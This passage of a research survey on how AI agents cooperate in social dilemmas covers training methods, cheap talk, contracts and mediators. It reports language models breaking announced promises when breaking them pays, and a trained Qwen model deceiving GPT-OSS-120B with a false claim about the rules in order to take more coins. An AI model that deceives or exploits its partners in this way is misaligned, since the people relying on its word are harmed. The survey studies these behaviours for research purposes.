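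Advantage Alignment was also tested on a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of the agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained exploiter scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 each, and no other method scored above 0.94. This is encouraging because retaliation in a group can also hurt agents that cooperated. However, the score comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how well a typical run would do.

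Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term vanishes when the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore will not disrupt stable cooperation, but it also will not move two agents away from constant defection once both have settled on it.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

The most detailed test of trained reciprocity in language models is by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They chose Advantage Alignment partly because the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, and a language model has billions. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, eight times in each of three ten-round, two-player games, using a different random seed each time.

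The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received a payoff of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. The researchers called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players can see all the values. They simultaneously name the amounts they want. If together they ask for more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their demands. Together they do best if each item goes to whoever values it more, but each player gains by demanding everything.

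Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each player gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. After the round, both see the hands and the demands, so a player can find out whether its partner lied.

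If both players always demand all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, the average is 50. The player with the losing hand has the most to gain from cheating, because it gets nothing by cooperating but can get coins worth 10 by claiming the winning hand if its partner believes it. If the partner then demanded everything for the rest of the game, the cheat would lose 22.5 a round on average. By the threshold formula above, cooperation would be stable if γ were at least 10/32.5, or about 0.31. Piche and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.96, so selfish agents had ample reason to sustain cooperation if they could find it.

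Piche and colleagues trained several models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against themselves, each on its own reward, and all of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began with some tendency to cooperate and lost it during training. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other their hands and then demanded all the coins.

The researchers compared this with training on the summed reward and with Advantage Alignment.

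| Trust-and-Split pairing | First agent's payoff per round | Second agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Summed reward with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

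When playing with each other, the agents trained on the summed reward achieved nearly perfect normalised welfare (almost 1, compared with 0.63 for Advantage Alignment). Against selfish agents, however, they earned 10 less than they would have by being selfish too, while Advantage Alignment agents lost only 1.3. Group payoff alone would hide this weakness. A selfish agent and a summed-reward agent earned 68.1 between them, compared with 56.2 for a selfish agent and an Advantage Alignment agent, because the summed-reward agent still gave coins to a partner that sometimes valued them more.

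The same figures suggest that if users could replace one kind of agent with another, selfish agents would take over a population of selfish and summed-reward agents, because they earn more whatever the proportions. In a population of selfish and Advantage Alignment agents, the Advantage Alignment agents earn more once they make up about a tenth of the population, which is close to the ninth that tit-for-tat needed in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

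Results were similar in the other two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and lost to a constant defector only in the first round. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 a round with copies of themselves, about 86 per cent of the maximum, while pairs of constant defectors averaged 82.5. Against a constant defector, they earned 82.0 to its 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 to the defector's 141.7. The agents also took some advantage of the unconditional cooperator, earning 134 to its 102.7.

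Prompting did not produce the same results. When Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game, it played it reasonably well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the two bargaining games.

The researchers also removed parts of the training method to see which mattered. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in all three games. The importance of the other two parts varied by game. Agents played about half their training games against earlier versions of themselves, and without this, cooperation in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. The researchers also compared each game with others that had the same random draws, which helped separate the effect of an agent's choices from luck. Leaving this out reduced the average in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0.

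### Opponents trained to exploit the agent

The selfish agents in the table had trained against each other, so they had no chance to learn how to exploit an Advantage Alignment agent. For a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new, selfish Qwen models against them in Trust-and-Split. The new models learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them the most against an agent that punishes greed.

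The same procedure did find weaknesses in other models. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, running at its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap in their rewards kept growing. One of its tricks, when it held scissors against rock, was to falsely claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had a similar outcome. Neither target had been trained in this game, so the contrast shows the value of training an agent for the situation it will face, and is not a fair comparison of general ability.

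The Advantage Alignment agent was robust to one kind of learner, but a stronger model or a different training method might find a weakness that these opponents missed. Piche and colleagues say that they have no worst-case bound. They also kept the agent fixed throughout, so the test doesn't show whether it would still retaliate after further training.

### Failed runs and what the training requires

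In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in constant defection, which skews the averages. If those two agents earned 27.5 when playing copies of themselves, the other six must have averaged about 46, much closer to the 49.9 of the summed-reward agents. The failed runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment seemed to exploit the summed-reward agents. If the two failures did as well against them as ordinary selfish agents did, the other six earned about 43 while their partners earned about 44. A developer who could identify and discard the failures would get better agents than the averages suggest, but discarding a quarter of the runs would waste a lot of computing time, since each run takes about 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

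Piche and colleagues report that in the poor runs, the models' language eventually broke down too, and their answers no longer followed the required format. The method did even worse on Olmo3 7B. With the prompt and settings that had worked for Qwen, all three training runs became unstable after about 400 steps and began to produce malformed text. The researchers didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so the method might still work on it, but they have no successful result outside the Qwen-2.5 family.

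The strength of the added term, β, must also be chosen carefully. Agents become greedy if β is too low, but if it is too high they can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the term is large when the agent's past advantages and its partner's current advantage are both negative. Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

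A more basic limitation is that training requires the partner's rewards, because the update includes the partner's advantage. Once trained, the agent needs only the information any player would have. A developer who trains a model against copies of itself already has both agents' rewards. But two companies that want their agents to learn from real dealings with each other would have to share reward data, the same obstacle that Hughes and colleagues saw in summed reward.

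### Learning to reciprocate without the partner's rewards

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents can learn to reciprocate from their own rewards alone. The researchers trained small sequence models, the general type of network that includes language models, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies drawn at random, and had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. The agents learned to cooperate with each other through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no opponent-shaping term.

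When the researchers removed the simple strategies from training, the learning agents ended up defecting. The same happened when they kept the simple strategies but told each agent who its partner was. Weis and colleagues explain these results in three steps, and tested each separately. Facing many unknown partners, an agent learns to adapt to its partner within a single game. A partner can exploit this by making cooperation the agent's best response while keeping the larger share for itself. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the effect. An agent that already knows who its partner is doesn't have to learn to adapt during the game, so this process never starts.

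Weis and colleagues see this as a promising route for language models because they already adapt to what happens in a conversation and are trained on many kinds of text and tasks. But the evidence so far comes from small networks playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, without the kind of messages or hidden information that made Trust-and-Split hard.

An agent can also estimate its partner's interests by using what it has learned from its own rewards. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) had agents learn the value of each combination of moves for themselves, then evaluate the same combination with the roles reversed. This works if the game has roughly the same structure for both players, even if the exact payoffs differ. Adding the partner's estimated value to the agent's own produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it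 produces a hostile one.

The cooperative policy alone had the same weakness as summed reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, it earned 0.7 a round while a selfish learner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues then had the agent switch to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps whenever its partner's behaviour had reduced its reward too far below what it would have earned with a cooperative partner. Against this agent, the same kind of selfish learner learned to cooperate, and together they earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6.

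Switching was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Average welfare was 18 with the purely cooperative agent, 16 with the switching agent and 14 with two selfish learners, although these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The game is hard partly because the players have to divide up the work, and an agent that stops cleaning to punish its partner for cleaning too little leaves the river dirtier for both. So far, the method handles only two players.

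Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to act as a learning rule. The network updates an agent's policy from that agent's own experience and payoffs, without seeing its partner's rewards or parameters. The rule exploits naive learners, but when both agents used it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they started from random policies and ended up cooperating with each other in 99.8 per cent of rounds. Pairs that used separately trained versions of the rule learned to cooperate in much the same way. Piche and colleagues did not report this useful check for their own agents.

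Lee and colleagues wanted to enter Advantage Alignment and LOQA in a tournament against their rule, but left both out because they could not reproduce either method's published results with its original settings. They tested the small-network versions. Piche and colleagues got Advantage Alignment to work on a language model, but three of them had also worked on the original method.

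## Letting agents talk: what non-binding messages change

A message channel is the least demanding cooperation mechanism, because nobody has to enforce anything and agents that already share a language need no new training. Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. A selfish agent can therefore say one thing and do another, and its partner has to work out when to believe it.

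### When a costless message is worth believing

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues, contrary to two common views, that messages with no direct effect on payoffs can still matter and that talking doesn't reliably lead players to an efficient outcome. Such messages matter because people respond to them, and their responses affect payoffs.

In their main example, a firm wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability regardless, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

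Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the cases between these extremes in 1982. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would like the firm to overestimate it by a small amount *b*. She can't credibly report an exact number, because she would add *b*, the firm would subtract it, and she would then add more. She can credibly say "low" or "high", though, if the line between them is in the right place. Call that line *a*. The firm's best estimate is *a*/2 when it hears "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 when it hears "high". With an ability of exactly *a*, Sally must find the two messages equally good, so the estimate she would like best, *a* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

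a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b

With *b* = 0.1, the line is at 0.3 and the firm's two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. If Sally's ability is 0.2, she most wants the firm to estimate 0.3. Saying "high" would lead to an estimate 0.35 above that, while saying "low" leads to one only 0.15 below it, so she truthfully says "low". If *b* is 0.25 or more, there is no such line and her message conveys no information. Messages can be more precise when the two parties' interests are closer.

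Talk can fail even when interests coincide. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the listener is then right to ignore her. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is absurd for people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Language models can presumably do the same, but agents that have to invent their own signals have no usual meaning to start from.

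### Announcing a move, and Aumann's objection

Before a game, agents mostly talk about what they plan to do. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't change how selfish players act, because defecting remains dominant whatever they have said. A player who plans to defect has good reason to promise cooperation, because it earns 3 instead of 1 if its partner cooperates. We can therefore expect both players to promise cooperation and then defect.

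In the Stag Hunt described earlier, by contrast, a hunter who says "stag" has reason to keep its word if its partner believes it. A hunter who plans to catch a hare gains nothing by lying, because it gets 0 whatever its partner does.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the second of these is fragile. He used these payoffs:

| | Column hunts hare | Column hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
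| **Row hunts hare** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **Row hunts stag** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Hunting stag together is still an equilibrium and the best outcome for both hunters. But a hare hunter now gets 8 if its partner hunts stag and 7 if its partner also hunts hare. Row therefore wants Column to hunt stag whatever Row plans to do, and will say "stag" in either case. By Aumann's reasoning, Column learns nothing from the message, so it still needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that Row will hunt stag before it does the same.

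Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that the effect of talk depends on whether people decide before or after speaking. Someone who has already settled on hare has a reason to lie about it, but someone who says they will hunt stag before deciding can reason that, if their partner believes them, stag is now the better choice.

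*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both ideas on 252 people, mostly students, in Barcelona. They played ten rounds of the Stag Hunt with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player marked their intended move on a slip of paper, and the other read it before choosing. The experiment used three versions of the game, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Senders announced stag 95 per cent of the time, and both players chose it in 86 per cent of cases. Without messages, both chose it in only 13 to 21 per cent, depending on the version.

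The same slips were almost useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Senders announced cooperation 79 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of all moves were cooperative. The results also fit Farrell's point about order fairly well. When Charness made senders choose their move before filling in the slip, play in the Stag Hunt became unpredictable and looked much more like play without messages.

Some evidence still supports Aumann's objection. Charness describes a 1997 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages. With Aumann-style payoffs, players who had both announced stag hunted it only half the time. In a similar game where a hare hunter had no reason to care what its partner did, they kept to the agreement 96 per cent of the time. Messages raised the share of stag choices in the Aumann-style game from 19 to 42 per cent, still far below the 86 per cent success rate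 in Barcelona. A reason to lie seems to weaken an agreement even when both players would benefit from keeping it.

In a laboratory experiment with three simple games, *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared hearing what a partner plans to do with seeing what the partner did last time. Both led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information, and which worked better depended on the game.

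The difference between the two games also matters if more successful agents multiply. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) traces the literature on this to Robson's "secret handshake" argument of 1990. If everyone hunts hare, a few newcomers can recognise each other by using a message nobody else sends. With Aumann's payoffs, they can hunt stag together for 9 each and hunt hare with everyone else for 7, so they do better than the rest and spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same message gets them 2 each instead of 1, but an agent that copies it and then defects gets 3 from every newcomer it meets, so the copycats take over and the message no longer helps anyone cooperate.

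### Promises that language models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often language models abandon an announced move. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-shot games for three to five players. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its move in private. Averaged over models and games, the move differed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for a small Qwen3 model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and hardly changed with group size.

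Breaking a promise in these games can sometimes help the group. In the fishing game, for example, three players can each catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two fish and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. The model can save the lake by catching only one fish or none, though if it catches none it gets nothing for itself.

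Shi and colleagues sorted deviations into four kinds, assuming the other players would do what they had announced. The last column shows how often models made each kind of deviation when it was available.

| Deviation | Effect on the model's own payoff | Effect on the group | Frequency when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gain | None, or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gain | Worse | 38.4% |
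| Altruistic | No gain | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | None, or worse | 19.3% |

Selfish deviations are the ones that matter in a social dilemma, and some models made them more often than the average suggests. In the public goods game, each player announced a contribution of zero to five tokens. A player could profit by breaking any of these six possible announcements except zero. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3 model broke about 83 per cent of their announcements, or five in six, so they evidently broke nearly every promise they could profit from breaking.

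The small Qwen3 model broke none of its promises in that game, but this probably wasn't a sign of honesty. It also stuck to its announcement almost every time in another game, where departing from it would often have saved effort without harming anyone else. The model may simply have repeated the number in the prompt.

The headline figure is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements. They tested every possible combination so that all the models would face the same incentives to break a promise. Many of these were promises no sensible agent would have made, such as high effort on a project where the others had announced none. A model that wrote its own announcements could avoid promises it would later have reason to break, or it could make generous ones to mislead. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own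 too. But people who make a promise often feel bound by it, and a model that has only read that it made one may have less reason to keep it. The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout, and no later round gave them a reason to protect their reputation.

The experiment does show that an announcement in a model's context is not enough to restrain the model when the instructions favour another move. Many models seemed to ignore it. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises, and about half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement. The share was 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 19 per cent for the larger Qwen3 model. But the models were asked for only brief reasoning, so leaving out the promise doesn't prove they overlooked it.

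### Models that talk before every round

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), language models wrote their own messages. Copies of four small open models played ten-round games in pairs, with or without exchanging one sentence before each round. The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (in which a player does best to cooperate if its partner defects) and Harmony (in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does). Each game was presented with six cover stories, and 100 pairs played each combination of model, game, cover story and messaging condition, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

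The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk makes agents more predictable. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. An agent that always defects never changes its move, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show more cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperation also rose from 58.6 to 82.1 per cent, and normalised welfare rose from 0.67 to 0.87.

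For two of the models, the individual results suggest a less interesting explanation than the models persuading each other to cooperate.

| Cooperation without → with messages | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% → 91% | 48% → 92% | 50% → 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% → 76% | 57% → 86% | 53% → 85% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% → 80% | 87% → 86% | 86% → 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% → 82% | 91% → 92% | 93% → 94% |

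Messages raised Qwen's and Granite's cooperation as much in Harmony, where there is no dilemma to solve, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without messages, most of their agents switched moves every round, regardless of the game. This looks like a quirk in how small models continue repetitive text, and adding messages broke the pattern. Falcon and Gemma had this problem less, and messages raised their cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by about ten percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of communication itself.

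Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with the latest message changed, to see what the models were responding to. Qwen's behaviour depended on the content. Its partner's real message made it steadier, while unrelated sentences about the sky and the grass made it less steady if they seemed to come from the partner. The same unrelated sentences steadied Falcon about as much as the real message did when they were shown as plain extra text. The models' responses also depended on whether the message matched the partner's last move. If the partner had cooperated, Gemma was more likely to switch after a message announcing selfish intentions than after a friendly one. If the partner had defected, it was more likely to switch after the friendly message.

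Talk backfired in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, all of which used stories about friends or teams. All four models are far smaller than the leading systems, so the size of the effects may not carry over to those systems.

### An agent that says "stag" and hunts hare

In those games every agent was free to keep its word, but in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) one agent never did. In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that fails in arbitrary or malicious ways. Four language models played five rounds of a Stag Hunt in which each got 10 if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, players that hunted hare got 3 and players that hunted stag got nothing. Before each round, every player broadcast one word. This channel had produced nearly perfect cooperation in an earlier study, which compared it with a training curriculum.

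El Mir and colleagues replaced one or two of the models with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. In another version, one scripted player hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining models hunted stag, with 20 games in each condition.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scripted liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
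| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar, half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

El Mir and colleagues report that group cooperation dropped to zero when the group included a constant liar, but the rules guaranteed this result because full cooperation required all four players to hunt stag. The other models' reactions are more informative. Nearly all of them trusted the messages in the first round. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 then mostly gave up on stag for good and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 kept trying to hunt stag and averaged 0.45, even though they sometimes acknowledged in their written reasoning that a player had repeatedly broken its promises.

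Giving up on the stag is the right response to a player that always lies, but not to one that lies half the time. If the three other players had all kept hunting stag, they would have averaged 5 points a round, compared with the 3 they could get from hares. They actually averaged 2.37. Agents that can judge others only by their messages and past moves can lose by trusting too much or too little, and the agents in this game had no way to exclude or fine the liar.

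The liar in this game wasn't selfish, since it earned 3 points a round by hunting hare when honest cooperation would have earned it 10. The experiment is therefore evidence about saboteurs and malfunctioning agents. An agent that lies for its own benefit is more of a danger in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where lying earns the liar more.

El Mir and colleagues also ran some games with no liar in which players could see only their two neighbours' messages. When the prompt told players about this restriction, all four hunted stag in just 5 per cent of rounds. When it didn't, all four hunted stag every time. The researchers suggest that knowing about hidden messages makes models treat the players they can't hear from as a risk. This may be right, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The one that disclosed the restriction asked the model to consider whether it was safe to cooperate,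 which invites doubt, and the other left out the number of players. Wording seems to matter a good deal, since even when every player could see every message, full cooperation was 70 per cent with the first style of prompt and 100 per cent with the second.

### Why people keep promises

People respond to talk more strongly than the theory of selfish players suggests. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, Balliet (2010) and Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2025), as evidence that communication is among the strongest influences on cooperation in social dilemmas. Earlier psychological research found that letting a group discuss its dilemma sharply reduces defection. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) concluded that this is largely because people make commitments during the discussion and then keep them.

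The simplest explanation is that people dislike lying. For the Stag Hunt, Charness notes a theoretical model in which even a tiny aversion to sending a false signal is enough to produce coordination on the better outcome. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, breaking a promise earns 1, so the dislike of lying would have to outweigh that gain. This may be why promises work better in some experiments than in others. The people in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma had only marked a slip of paper for a stranger, and most were willing to go back on it.

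Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed a different explanation in 2006: people feel guilty about letting others down. On this account, what matters is what the partner expects. Suppose Column cooperates, and believes that Row will do the same with probability τ. Column then expects to get 2τ on average. If Row defects, Column gets nothing, a disappointment of 2τ. Suppose each unit of Column's disappointment costs Row *g* in guilt. Row gains 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if

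2gτ > 1

With *g* = 0.7, Row defects if Column thinks Row is 50 per cent likely to cooperate, because the guilt from defecting is only 0.7. If Row's promise raises Column's confidence to 90 per cent, the guilt rises to 1.26 and Row cooperates. A promise can therefore give people a reason to keep it, if their partner believes it.

Both explanations depend on what the players already value. A message channel adds nothing to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma unless at least some players mind lying or disappointing others. A designer who wants AI agents to keep their word in such a game would have to either train them to care about doing so or make their promises enforceable.

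Repeated games need less goodwill. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each and mutual defection 17, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 37 and left the other with nothing. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. A player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection could therefore expect these totals:

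| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always defect** | 105 | 85 |

The choice between grim trigger and constant defection is a Stag Hunt. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and grim trigger is the better choice if a player is only about 27 per cent sure that its partner will play it too. Aumann's worry also applies here, because even a constant defector would like its partner to play grim trigger. If talk works here as it did in Barcelona, it should help a great deal.

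People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds without any chat, and in 84 per cent when they could chat once before the game began. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. GPT-5.2 itself started by cooperating nearly every time, even without chat, so the change was mainly in people's behaviour. Chat seems to have convinced them that they could trust the AI to cooperate.

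People who chatted every round cooperated about eight percentage points less with another person than with the AI, but this gap was no longer statistically clear by the last three games. In one-shot games without communication, other researchers have found people cooperate less with machines and feel less guilty about exploiting them. Guilt may have mattered less here because keeping a promise was also the profitable choice. Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing each other without chat, so they can't tell whether talk helps more with a person or with a machine. They also ran the games without chat at a different university from the games with AI chat, though they expect this to make little difference because both universities drew on similar students.

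Chat also changed the players' strategies. The researchers classed about 40 per cent of people as constant defectors without chat, and almost none with it. Among people who chatted before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against another person and unconditional cooperation against the AI. Unconditional cooperation would leave people open to exploitation by a less cooperative system. However, these players encountered so little defection that some might have retaliated if GPT-5.2 had defected more often.

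People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected despite their threat of punishment, they carried out the threat only about half the time. A partner that learned this could defect at less risk than the threats implied.

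## Letting agents commit: contracts, mediators and conditional promises

A selfish agent can break a promise that is backed only by words. A commitment either prevents the agent from breaking its promise or penalizes it for doing so, which lets others rely on the promise without knowing anything about the agent's character. Selfish agents can then cooperate even in a single round with a stranger.

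Commitments need outside support, though. Somebody has to collect the fines a contract imposes or carry out a mediator's plan, and players making conditional promises must be able to inspect each other's promises.

### A contract that fines defectors

Suppose the players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

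| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Row and Column now each earn 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. The example comes from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), where each payoff is 3 lower.

The fine doesn't have to be 1.5. With a fine of *f*, a player facing a cooperator earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *f* by defecting. A player facing a defector earns *f* by cooperating, because the defector pays the fine, and 1 by defecting. Both comparisons favour cooperation if

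f > 1

The threshold is 1 because a player gives up 1 by cooperating. In the three-player public goods game, where contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5, any fine above 0.5 that is split between the other two players has the same effect. If everyone cooperates, nobody pays a fine.

Selfish players have a good reason to sign, since each can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it. But if Row expects Column to refuse, Row's signature makes no difference, so refusing and then defecting remains an equilibrium. It is fragile because a player never loses by signing. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if everyone prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediators can both support the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. However, mutual defection in social dilemmas also remains an equilibrium.

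Contracts can also achieve things the other mechanisms can't, because they move payoff from one player to another. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, Row can do Column a favour worth 10, but gets nothing for helping and would earn 1 by refusing. A mediator can't change this, since helping leaves Row worse off however the players coordinate. If Column commits to pay 5 for the favour, both end up with 5.

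### Gifts and one-sided promises

The contract above is binding, and neither player's obligation takes effect unless the other's does too. Without either of these features, it can fail.

Suppose the players can only give each other gifts after the game. Row might offer Column 1.5 for cooperating. But once Column has cooperated, paying would gain Row nothing, so a selfish Row keeps the money. Column foresees this and defects. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that gifts don't change a game's Nash equilibria. A gift can still work as a bribe if the players will meet again.

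Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games that begin with each player making binding promises of payment, without needing the other's agreement. They found that the players don't always reach an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and making an offer costs nothing.

Such promises can go wrong in the running game. If only Row makes a promise, to pay Column 1.1 for cooperating, Column cooperates because the payment is slightly more than it would gain by defecting. But Row has promised nothing about its own move, so it defects, which still earns it 1 more. Row ends up with 1.9 and Column with 1.1. Both do better than under mutual defection, but their total is 3, compared with 4 if both had cooperated.

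Two promises don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each player binds itself to pay 1.5 if it defects, which would produce the same payoffs as the contract. Row can do better by withdrawing its promise. Column would still cooperate to avoid its own fine, so Row could defect and earn 3 instead of 2. Column has the same incentive, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues take Jackson and Wilkie's results to mean that one-sided promises of payment can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract that both players must accept avoids this problem, because a player that withdraws also releases its partner.

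The order of players' offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* compares this model with one in which two players make binding offers in turn, and finds that taking turns supports more of a certain type of efficiency.

### A mediator that acts for whoever signs up

A mediator can produce cooperation without transferring money. Each player can delegate its decision to the mediator or choose for itself, and all players know the mediator's plan in advance. In the running game, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate. If only one delegates, it defects on that player's behalf.

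| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating always earns Row more than cooperating directly. Compared with defecting, it earns Row 1 more if Column delegates and the same otherwise. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player whose partner defects gains nothing by delegating.

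That equilibrium would probably not last if users kept switching to more successful agents. Suppose a fraction *d* of a population delegates and everyone else defects. A delegator earns 1 + *d* on average and a defector earns 1, so delegators do better however few there are. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, needed a minimum share of the population before it could spread. If delegating carried a fee of 0.1, delegators would do better than defectors only if they made up more than a tenth of the population.

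The mediator's plan must be designed more carefully for larger groups. In the three-player public goods game, suppose the mediator contributes on behalf of anyone who delegates. If two players delegate, the third earns 2 by staying out and keeping its unit, but only 1.5 by joining them. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, the player who stays out earns 1, and delegating is again weakly dominant. This stricter plan works better among selfish players, but it lets one malicious or faulty agent stop the group from cooperating. A contract that everyone must sign has the same weakness.

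Players must also trust the mediator to follow its announced plan. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of drivers who let a navigation system choose their route. The system can coordinate the drivers who use it, but a driver who suspects it favours other customers has less reason to follow its directions.

### Programs that read each other

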